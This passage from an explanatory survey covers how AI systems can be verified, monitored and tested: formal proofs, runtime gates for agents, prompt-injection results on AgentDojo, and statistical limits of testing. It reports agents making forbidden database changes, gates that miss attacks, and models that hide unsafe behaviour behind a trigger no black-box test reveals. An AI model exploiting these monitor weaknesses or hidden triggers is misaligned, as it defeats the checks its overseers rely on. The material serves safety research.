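The engineers who verified Airbus's software could use facts that its programmers knew. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement, might provide similar facts about trained networks.

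Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in 2024 on small transformers that return the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, one way to prove that the network is accurate is to run it on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. If the network works by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it, in the simplest case a verifier needs to compare the attention scores of only 2,016 pairs of numbers and bound how much the smaller numbers can still affect the result. Zhang and colleagues note that the facts behind such proofs were crafted by hand. Shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees when the explanation left out part of the network's behavior, because the proof had to use worst-case bounds for that part.

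*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) went further on a simpler task, choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a quotation. In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, Somani verified that the part responsible for this choice works on all 128 possible inputs. That few inputs can be tested one by one. Somani also used a solver to prove that no small change to the numbers just before the output alters the choice, which testing could not establish because there are infinitely many such changes.

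Before verifying part of a model the size of GPT-2 small, Somani first had to replace the model's attention and activation functions with simpler ones, remove a step that rescales the numbers in each layer, and substitute short written programs for some of the attention heads. The verified part has three connections and makes the right choice on 1,280 fixed prompts. The proof covers only that part and those prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the set. For the very similar task of matching brackets, no small part of the model was exactly right, and Somani needed all 144 attention heads.

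In one of the small experiments, Somani installed a written program in the 8,000-parameter model and retrained it. The model performed well again but had learned to bypass the program, so a proof about the program would have been correct but would have explained nothing about the model's answers. Somani prevented a bypass from forming in the larger model by freezing all its other parameters during the final adjustment.

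### Specifying privacy and harm

Even with better verifiers, somebody would have to state the rule precisely before anyone could prove that the payment assistant never emails private information to a stranger. A list of forbidden strings is easy to check but misses paraphrases of the private information.

A stricter rule, the confidentiality rule that Pérez-Acle studied, would require every email to a stranger to be the same whatever the private facts are. It covers all paraphrases and secret codes without needing a definition of meaning. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express such rules because it allows a specification to compare several runs of one network. But the rule also forbids some nearly harmless replies. Suppose a stranger asks to meet the owner on Tuesday, when the owner is having surgery. The assistant should decline, but without the surgery it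 should accept. Its reply depends on a private fact and therefore breaks the rule, although "Tuesday doesn't work" discloses almost nothing. To permit such replies, someone would have to specify how much a reply may depend on which facts, which is nearly the original problem.

The remaining option is a learned judge, but then the guarantee covers only the judge's verdicts. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees hold only relative to the checking program the evaluator chooses.

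"Causes no harm" is harder still, because it concerns consequences as well as words. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that people disagree about what counts as harm, and that their views change, partly under the influence of AI systems. It adds that consequences may depend on facts that nobody knows yet. For example, an AI system might help a drug company improve how a protein binds, which seems harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar mechanism.

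Whether an action counts as harmful also depends on the time horizon. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer in 2000. If transformers eventually do great damage, the invention would count as harmful under a standard based on outcomes, but no check in 2000 could have applied that standard. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging actions on what was knowable at the time. A specification could do the same, but would then cover only foreseeable harm. Großmann also discusses a proposal to settle disagreements using principles that come out of a fair process, and replies that people would then have to define a fair process. This is a reasonable objection to a universal definition of harm, but it matters less for a hospital or a bank that already has procedures for setting its own rules. Großmann accepts that narrow targets, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved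 actions, can be precise.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues propose to address the consequences of a system's behavior by adding a mathematical model of the world. Their framework also needs a safety specification and a verifier, which either proves that the system meets the specification in the model or puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

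The most serious objection, which Großmann's pathogen illustrates, is that a world model can't contain facts that nobody knows. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model only has to cover the effects that matter for the specification, and that it should err on the side of caution by over-approximating them where possible. For the payment cap, a cautious model might assume that the bank could execute any payment twice. The verifier could then guarantee the $500 limit only if the assistant orders at most $250 per recipient per day, so a tenant who owes $400 could no longer pay the rent in one day. This is another false alarm, caused this time by uncertainty about the world. Similarly, a model cautious enough to allow for unknown pathogens might forbid almost all research in biology.

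The framework also permits several world models with different probabilities. Suppose its users give 99% weight to a model in which the chance of a violation is at most 0.1%, and can say nothing about the other 1%. The guaranteed limit is then

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1%. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the model, so a better verifier would hardly lower it. The 99% is also a human judgment that the verifier can't check.

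Another objection is that large networks are too hard to verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions that researchers could instead extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code that they can verify. It also acknowledges that some knowledge is hard to express as code. For example, a physicist can usually write a program for steering a rocket, but not one that recognizes the physicist's mother the way the physicist does. The method would lose this second kind of knowledge, which probably accounts for much of what makes language models useful.

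Großmann also argues that systems that are safe individually can cause harm together, for instance through competition. The framework can handle this in principle, because the world model may include other AI systems. But the world model then has to predict how those systems will behave, which is what the verifier was supposed to establish for a single system.

By 2026, researchers had made the three parts work together for small machines. One of the competition's benchmarks tests a controller for a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. The specification requires the controller to keep bringing the drone closer to a stable state. The network under test includes a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations of flight. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 instances, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. The proofs hold for the imitation, so they apply to a real drone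 only as far as the imitation is accurate.

The *Singapore Consensus* says that sound abstractions remain hard to construct even for physical laws, which provide equations to imitate. The payment assistant deals mostly with people, whose behavior has no comparable equations, and its world model would have to cover every message that a landlord, a relative or a fraudster might send.

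## Runtime monitoring of programs and AI agents

No verifier can determine in advance, for every program the payment assistant might write, whether the program will ever make a forbidden payment. A runtime monitor avoids this problem by letting the program run and checking each payment when the program attempts it. To enforce a $500 daily cap, the monitor only has to add the attempted payment to the day's total and compare the result with the cap.

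Runtime monitoring can replace prediction for some rules, but not all, because a monitor must judge each step from the steps so far and act before the step takes effect.

### Safety and liveness

A run is the sequence of actions a program takes, which may go on forever. A prefix is the beginning of a run, up to some finite point. A prefix is bad if every possible continuation violates the rule, so that nothing the program does later can put things right. The definitions that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker use in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) amount to this:

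- A rule is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix.
- A rule is a liveness property if no prefix is bad, so every finite run can still continue in a way that satisfies the rule.

The payment cap is a safety property. The bad prefix ends with the payment that takes the day's total above $500, and a refund doesn't change the fact that the assistant made that payment. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because the answer may still come however long a customer has waited.

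Many rules combine safety and liveness. "Pay the plumber exactly once" requires that the assistant never pay twice, which is a safety property, and that it pay at some point, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, showed that every rule about single runs splits into a safety part and a liveness part.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

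*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would violate a rule. Firewalls and most operating system access controls work this way. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

To stop a run that violates the rule, the monitor must decide from finitely many steps, so it will also stop every other run that begins with those steps. Some of those runs might have satisfied the rule. A monitor can therefore stop all the bad runs and none of the good ones only if every bad run has a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning that no good run shares. Rules that meet this condition are called safety properties.

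The monitor can be simple. To enforce "never send a message after reading a file", it needs two states. In the first, it permits everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, where it terminates the program if the program tries to send a message.

A monitor that can only stop the program also can't enforce some safety properties. "No customer waits longer than 60 seconds" is a safety property, because nothing can undo the violation once a customer has waited 61 seconds. But the customer keeps waiting after the program stops, so the monitor can't prevent the violation. Schneider points out that a monitor could enforce a limit of 60 program steps, since a stopped program takes no more steps.

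The confidentiality rule fails for another reason. Whether a run breaks it depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only the actual run.

| Rule | Kind of rule | Can a monitor enforce exactly this rule by stopping the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no recipient more than $500 a day | Safety | Yes |
| Answer every request eventually | Liveness | No |
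| Answer every request within 60 seconds | Safety | No, because the clock keeps running |
| Publish the same report for either secret | Compares several runs | No |

The last row concerns only exact enforcement. A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as "publish nothing after reading the secret", but it will also block some harmless reports. Stopping a program early never violates a safety property, so a monitor can always be stricter than the property requires.

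The program must not be able to alter the monitor, and the monitor's terms must match what the program actually does. Schneider's example rule about messages and files is only as reliable as the monitor's list of the ways the program can send a message, which someone has to compile by studying the program.

### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than let a program continue or stop it. Ligatti and colleagues analyzed monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. Such a monitor can hold back an action, let the program continue as if the action had happened, and carry it out once the whole sequence of actions is known to be acceptable.

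A rule might require every withdrawal from a savings account to be followed by a deposit of the same amount into a checking account. This is not a safety property, because a withdrawal without a deposit breaks the rule only until the deposit arrives. A monitor that can only stop the program must either block all withdrawals or risk the program ending between the withdrawal and the deposit. A monitor that can delay actions holds the withdrawal until the program requests the deposit, then releases both. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

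This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when the actions so far satisfy it at infinitely many points in the run. In a run that satisfies the property, the monitor therefore keeps reaching points where it can release the actions it has held. Every safety property is a renewal property, but some liveness properties are not, such as the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program could open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every file, but it always has at least one open, so a monitor that waits until all files are closed would never release anything.

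The larger practical limit is that many actions can't be delayed. If the assistant emails a plumber to ask for a quote, the monitor can't hold the email back and let the assistant continue as if it had been sent, because the plumber will reply only to a real email. Ray therefore treats the actions of AI agents as irreversible and proves that a gate, which must decide before each action takes effect, can enforce strictly fewer rules than a monitor that can hold actions back. Letting the gate replace an action with another, such as a smaller payment, doesn't allow it to enforce more rules, though it can make the agent more useful.

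Holding back an action's effects until they have been checked is easier inside a computer. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) applies this idea to agents that run commands on a computer. The text of a command such as "run this script" reveals little about its effects, and no tool can work them out for every script. Tether instead runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system and records which files it reads and writes. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether copies the changes to the real system. Otherwise it discards them. A network request can't be undone once it leaves the machine, so Tether holds each one and checks it before forwarding it.

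Tether also labels files. Suppose a company's inventory is labeled sensitive and a status report is labeled public. Tether lets the agent upload the report to an outside website. If the agent then copies the inventory into the report, Tether relabels the report as sensitive and blocks the same upload command it allowed before. The labels can overestimate how far data has spread, because when a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved from the first to the second, even if it didn't.

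With one policy for all tasks, Tether wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark of coding agents and 5.0% on another. It stopped every attack within its scope. That scope excludes runs that touched things Tether doesn't trace in detail, such as databases, and attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges.

### Handing control to a simpler program

Blocking an action helps only if doing nothing is safe. A car at full speed or an aircraft in flight needs somebody to take over.

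The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance controller to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second (Crenshaw 2008). The high-assurance controller is simple enough to verify by proof, even when the high-performance one is too complex. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs a sophisticated new controller with an older design based on the 747's.

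Suppose a neural network is driving a car toward a wall at 20 meters per second. A backup controller can only brake, at 5 meters per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop the car. A monitor checks the car every tenth of a second. At worst, the network accelerates at its maximum of 3 meters per second squared until the next check. The car would travel about 2 meters in that time, reach 20.3 meters per second, and then need 41.2 meters to stop. So if the wall is at least 43.3 meters away, the monitor can leave the network in control until the next check, whatever the network does. If the wall is closer, the monitor switches to the backup controller.

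At every check, either the brakes are already on or they will still be able to stop the car at the next check, so by induction the car never hits the wall. The proof uses no facts about the network. The monitor checks only whether the car can recover from the network's command, not whether the command is a good one.

The numbers show what the method needs:

- The monitor must be able to observe the state. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 meters, the brakes have to take over 2 meters earlier.
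- There must be enough time to act. With one check per second, the car could travel 21.5 meters and reach 23 meters per second before the next check, so the monitor would need 74.4 meters.
- The fallback must work. On ice, where the brakes might manage only 1 meter per second squared, stopping takes 200 meters.

The proof relies on a model of the car, so it may not hold on ice. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) add an uncertainty monitor to the Simplex design. The monitor can also trigger the switch, which lets the design handle some physical failures as well as software faults.

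A shield is a similar monitor for a learned policy, meaning a trained rule for choosing actions. Ray notes that shields usually assume a finite model of the environment and a condition that a program can check exactly. The shield can then be computed in advance. For example, a robot in a corridor with a charger at one end uses one unit of charge per time step, whether it moves or waits, and must never run out of power away from the charger. The designer first marks all the states that violate this condition. The designer then marks the states from which every available action leads to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no more to mark. The unmarked states are those in which the charge is at least the distance to the charger.

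The shield permits an action only if it leads to an unmarked state. With 12 units of charge at distance 10, the robot may go one step farther out, which leaves 11 units at distance 11. From there, the shield permits only steps back. It intervenes long before the battery is empty, because once it is empty no action would help. Other researchers have extended the method to partly random environments, using shields based on probabilities.

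Enforcing the payment cap doesn't require such lookahead, because the assistant can always choose not to pay. If the rent must also arrive on time, the fallback could be a standing order, with part of each day's limit reserved for it.

### Counting payments and judging emails

A gate enforces a rule perfectly if it blocks every violation and never interferes with an agent that obeys the rule. The rules it can enforce perfectly are the safety properties whose bad prefixes it can recognize with its own memory and the facts it receives. The payment cap qualifies because the only memory the gate needs is a counter for each recipient and day.

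An owner with many rules may also want to check them before use, for example to see whether a rule can ever block anything. This runs into the old problem, because a set of rules is itself a kind of program. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer the question for all rules written with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. The question is decidable in a restricted language where counters only go up and rules compare each counter with a fixed number. Once a total has passed a fixed number such as $500, the size of the excess doesn't matter, so there are finitely many cases to check. Recipients don't affect one another's totals, so checking one recipient is enough. The restricted language still covers spending caps, quotas and "send nothing after the owner revokes access".

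For the privacy rule, the gate needs a judge, usually a language model, that scores how likely each email is to be a violation. The gate blocks emails that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless emails. The information available to the judge limits how good this trade-off can be, and Ray points out that no combination of judges that see the same information can beat that limit. Beating it requires additional information, such as whose operation the email is about.

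The owner can still get a guarantee by testing the judge on n known violations, provided that future violations resemble them. The owner sets the threshold at the lowest score among the known violations, so the next violation gets past the gate only if it scores lower than all n. Each of the n + 1 emails is equally likely to have the lowest score, so this happens with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With 19 examples, the owner can certify that the gate misses at most 5% of violations.

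This works for any judge, but a poor one will block many harmless emails. Longer tasks also need more examples, because Ray's basic method divides the allowed risk by the number of actions. To keep the risk below 5% over 50 actions, it allows a miss rate of 0.1% per action, which takes at least 999 examples. A variant avoids this division by testing the judge on whole tasks.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while outsiders try to mislead them. The instructions comprised 97 legitimate requests and 35 violations, which were the outsiders' goals. Depending on the judge, a random violation scored higher than a random legitimate request 66% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To certify a miss rate of 5%, every judge had to block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, because Ray used half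 the examples to set the threshold, and with 18 violations the method cannot certify a miss rate below 1/19, or 5.3%. At a target miss rate of 10%, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests.

Stronger models face the same trade-off. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested models as judges of finished customer-service conversations in which an agent could change a company's database. Human reviewers had identified 11 conversations with a forbidden change and 55 that were correct in every respect. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11 conversations with a forbidden change and failed 11 of the 55 correct ones. When it also received the company's policy, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but failed 40 of the 55 correct conversations.

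A check that used no model also caught all 11 and wrongly failed only two of the correct conversations. It compared whether the agent had changed the database with whether the task called for a change. Someone had to specify for each task whether a change was needed, and the check could not verify the content of an expected change.

### Tracking where information came from

A monitor can also enforce the privacy rule by checking where an email's content came from instead of what it means. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that records every message, tool call and result, and which earlier events may have influenced each one. A typical rule blocks an email to an outsider if it depends on both sensitive data and untrusted input, such as a document from the web. Dependence carries over from step to step,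 so an email based on a summary of a confidential file also depends on the file.

Such a rule needs no judgment about wording, and it applies whatever the agent's reason for writing the email. In tests on AgentDojo, FORGE allowed about as few successful attacks as an existing method for controlling information flow, while agents completed considerably more tasks. Palumbo and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes that FORGE sees every action before it takes effect, that its record of events and dependencies is accurate, and that the policy expresses what the user wants.

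The method replaces the privacy rule with a different one. Like the confidentiality rule, the new rule blocks some nearly harmless replies, such as declining a stranger's invitation because of an entry in the owner's medical calendar. It would not protect a private fact in a file that nobody marked as sensitive.

Models can use information about where an instruction came from, but not all do so reliably. In one of Ray's tests, each pair of cases had the same action and instruction and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorized (tool-output) case higher in about 97% of pairs, while one with 3 billion parameters did so in 56%, little better than chance.

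### When blocking changes what comes next

One way to evaluate a gate is to count the violations it would have blocked in records of an agent working without one. This is sound if the agent's actions don't depend on the gate, but an agent may try something else when the gate blocks an action.

Suppose two assistants behave identically without a gate, and each sometimes tries to send a forbidden email. When a gate blocks the email, one gives up and the other attempts a new violation. Their records without the gate are the same, so nobody can tell from them how much blocking each assistant will need to stay within the rules. Ray proves this in general. Predicting a gate's effect requires a model of how the agent responds to it, or an experiment with the gate in place.

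If such a model exists, one can compute the best gate, which weighs how suspicious an action looks against what would probably follow if the gate blocked it. In a small artificial model with two attempts, Ray compared gates that kept the risk of a violation at 5%. The penalty, which mainly measured blocked legitimate actions, was 0.551 for a gate that used the full history and 1.137, about twice as much, for a gate with a fixed threshold.

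Ray also ran a real agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Share of tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |
| Gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks, but largely by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The milder gate's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant.

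In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the milder gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behavior. This follows only if the agent would otherwise have done the same thing in both runs. Chance variation between runs could also explain some of these attacks. Either way, the milder gate reduced successful attacks by a net seven, far fewer than the 29 it seemed to prevent.

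### Two studies of the same airline

Two 2026 studies measured gates on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers, and reached different results. In the airline part, the agent receives a written policy that covers, for example, which reservations customers may cancel. The software tools don't enforce the policy, so if the agent cancels a non-refundable ticket, the tool carries out the cancellation and reports no error.

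Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of one agent's failures were of this silent kind. They wrote four gates, each a short program that uses the current database to check the proposed action against one rule. If the action breaks the rule, the gate blocks it and returns a reason, and the agent can try again.

The gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 trials, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a replication with 750. The share of tasks the model solved in all five trials rose from 8% to 26%. Blocking made the agent more useful as well as safer, because an improper cancellation would have made the task fail anyway. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate intervened at least once, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change on the other 24 tasks was not significant. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from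 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not replicate this result.

The gates differed greatly in quality. The cancellation gate blocked 161 actions, all correctly, and was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was right in only two of 42 cases. A deterministic program can consistently apply a rule that is wrong. The gates also let an action through if their own code crashed, so the guarantee covers only checks that finish.

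Im ran 2,160 episodes with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, in the airline part and a retail part. Without gates, agents made a forbidden change to the database in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail episodes. Adding gates made no significant difference.

| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| What checks an action | Four short programs | A language model, GPT-4.1-mini |
| What it reads | The proposed action and the database | The proposed action and a shortened record of the conversation |
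| After a rejection | Blocks the action and gives a reason | Asks for up to two corrections, then blocks only in the strictest condition |
| Airline episodes per model and condition | 250, and 750 in the replication | 150 |
| Main measure | Completed tasks | Forbidden changes |

Part of the difference may be chance. In the strictest condition, GPT-4.1-mini made forbidden changes in 24 of 150 airline episodes, down from 31. This drop could be a real effect that is too small for a sample of this size to confirm. For GPT-4.1, the number stayed at 27.

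The design of the gates probably matters more. In Im's strictest condition, a change could reach the database only if the checking model approved it, so the model must have approved the forbidden changes in all 51 of those episodes. A program that reads the fare class and booking time from the database doesn't make this kind of mistake if its author encoded the rule correctly. False claims by customers don't affect it either. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with Reddy and colleagues' gates handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

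Im's gates also blocked legitimate requests. The checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message, and 59% of the results from retail tools were longer than that. In one episode, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status, which appeared at character 950. Im traced this fault in two episodes and did not measure how often it occurred. The truncation violates the first condition for Simplex because the monitor could not observe the state it had to judge.

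Neither study isolates the cause. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons their gates returned may have helped the agent, apart from the blocking, and that they wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks. Running both kinds of gate on the same agents, with the same messages after each rejection, would separate these effects.

Neither study found a benefit in the retail part. In Reddy and colleagues' study, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a change that was not significant and that they attribute largely to a programming error in a gate. In Im's tests with GPT-4.1, 17 retail episodes failed only with the strictest gates and four failed only without them, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The retail tools already refuse many forbidden changes and report an error, so a separate gate can prevent little more and can still block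 legitimate actions. Developers who control the tools can put a rule such as the payment cap directly into the function that makes payments.

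## What testing can say about behavior not yet seen

The owner of a gate like Ray's tests its judge on examples to learn how many violations it misses, and learns about the model behind the gate in the same way. Where nobody can state a rule precisely, as with the privacy rule, most of the evidence about what a system will do comes from tests. A test covers only one input, whereas a proof by abstraction covers a whole set. Any conclusion about untested inputs therefore depends on statistics and on how closely those inputs resemble the tested ones.

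### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is 3/n or more, this chance is at most e⁻³, or just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that a tester who follows this rule will make a false claim in at most 5% of test series, whatever the true failure rate is.

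After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000. At that rate, a product with a billion uses a day would fail a million times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't establish that. Supporting a limit of one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure.

To test the payment assistant's privacy rule, people might read 1,000 of its emails and find no disclosures. The upper limit on the disclosure rate is then 0.3%, so an assistant that sends 1,000 emails a year could still make about three disclosures a year. If the readers miss half of all disclosures, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

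A single failure in n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Developers will usually want to retrain the model after a failure, but the count of clean tests then restarts from zero. Testing one version after another until one passes doesn't work either. Suppose every version fails once in 1,000 uses on average. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 fresh tests, so the chance that at least one of 20 passes is about 64%. The developers would then release that version even though it is no better than those that failed.

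### Ultra-high reliability

Aviation authorities commonly set a limit of one per billion flight hours on failures that could destroy an airliner. Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot show that software meets such a limit.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the tests would take far too long. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than once per billion hours would require three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years.

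Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system uses the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions is wrong on at most one input in 10,000, which about 30,000 tests without a failure can support. If their errors are independent, at least two versions are wrong together on at most about three inputs in 100 million. But checking this directly would take about 100 million tests, as many as testing the combined system. Assuming independence isn't safe either. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs that different people had written from the same specification failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Two language models trained on similar data may well share mistakes too, which matters when one checks the other.

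In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what someone should believe after a system passes every test. In a simple version of their argument, the person starts by considering every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After the system passes n tests, the probability that it will also pass the next n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is slightly more than one half when n is large. After it passes 3,000 tests, the probability of a million more uses without a failure is about 0.3%.

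Someone with other evidence, such as a proof or a good understanding of the design, can be much more confident, but then the tests add little. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a program never fails and sees a 1% chance that it fails once in 10,000 runs on average. A thousand tests without a failure would reduce that 1% only to 0.91%.

Unlike flight software, a language model can be tested in millions of short conversations at once, so three billion short tests would be expensive but not impossible. People couldn't read them all, and a learned judge makes mistakes. If it raised a false alarm on one conversation in 1,000, someone would have to find the few real failures among three million false alarms.

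### Tests that differ from use

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same source as real use. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 rewordings of each of 30 situations, and the system's behavior depends mainly on the situation, the effective number of tests is closer to 30, which supports a limit of 10% rather than 0.1%.

Real use also changes after release. Customers find new uses for a product, and fraudsters study it and adjust their messages. Even if the tests include every kind of input, some kinds may be much rarer in the tests than in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers tested it on few snowy roads and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. The paper calculates how far such a difference can mislead a tester who sees only outputs, like the one in Agarwal's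 statistical argument.

Srivastava considers a model that behaves differently when its input meets some condition, such as snow on the road. Four quantities matter:

- ε is an upper limit on the share of test inputs that meet the condition.
- δ is a lower limit on the share of inputs in real use that meet it.
- L is the difference between the model's average loss when the condition is met and when it is not, where loss is a measure of harm from 0 to 1.
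- m is the number of tests, drawn at random from the test inputs.

The tester wants to estimate the average loss in real use. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs except when the condition is met, and proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error for at least one of them is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose the payment assistant discloses private information whenever an email claims to come from the owner's accountant, and never otherwise. An email with a disclosure has a loss of 1 and any other email a loss of 0, so L = 1. Such messages made up one in 1,000 of last year's emails, from which the tester draws 1,000 tests, but a fraudster then makes them one in five. So ε = 0.001, δ = 0.2 and m = 1,000. The chance that all the tests miss the condition is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the bound is

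(0.2 × 1/4) × 0.37 ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points.

A more direct argument doubles this bound. If all the tests miss the condition, both assistants produce the same results and get the same estimate. Their true failure rates are 0% and 20%, so the two errors add up to at least 20 percentage points and average at least 10. The tests all miss the condition 37% of the time, so the average error overall is at least 3.7 points. In those cases, the rule of three would also lead the tester to claim a failure rate below 0.3% for the unsafe assistant, which fails 20% of the time in use.

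The bound falls quickly as the number of tests grows. With 2,996 tests, the chance of meeting the condition at least once is 95%, which is the rule of three again. At 10,000 tests, the bound is practically zero. This understates the difficulty of real testing, because the comparison involves only two models and the tester knows in advance how often each fails in use. A real tester who saw ten disclosures in 10,000 emails would probably report a rate of 0.1%, which is 200 times too low, because the tests don't show how common such emails will become.

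A tester who thinks of the condition can test it separately; for example, a single email from a false accountant would expose this assistant. Choosing tests cleverly doesn't help if dangerous inputs are scattered without a pattern among all possible inputs, because m tests then find one with probability at most mε. Srivastava also argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could build a model whose unsafe behavior no efficient black-box test would reveal.

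These are worst cases, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models contain such conditions. Snow and fraud also have recognizable patterns. In practice, testers still have to think of the right conditions, and a model may respond to a combination that nobody has considered.

### Forecasting rare behavior

Pass-or-fail tests also discard useful information. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behavior, even when the behavior is far too rare to appear in one try. It then estimates the highest probability to expect among many more queries.

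For each query with probability p, Jones and colleagues compute the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is, such as one query in 100 or one in 1,000. They extend this line to estimate scores for rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives some reason to expect a straight line, though it also allows other shapes.

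On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Chance that this query succeeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 | Forecast |

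A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But the forecast is that 100,000 queries will probably include one that causes a failure about one time in seven.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the sample sizes they tried, their method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, underestimated it in 72%. The errors of their method were therefore more often overestimates.

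A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be calculated without sampling any responses, but real misuse can succeed with many different sentences. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and searched them for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

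Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of many queries produces the unwanted output, which can be high even when each query alone is unlikely to produce it.

BEAVER, the verifier that proves bounds on the probability that a response to a given prompt has some property, could make the measurements for individual queries more reliable, but not the extrapolation from them to deployment. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test sample, while popular products handle billions of requests. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

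The method works when danger increases gradually from one query to the next, so that the riskiest test queries give some warning of worse ones. Srivastava's unsafe model is exactly as likely to misbehave as the safe model until the condition is met, and then the probability jumps, so a sample that misses the condition contains no trend to extrapolate.

### Looking for the condition inside the model

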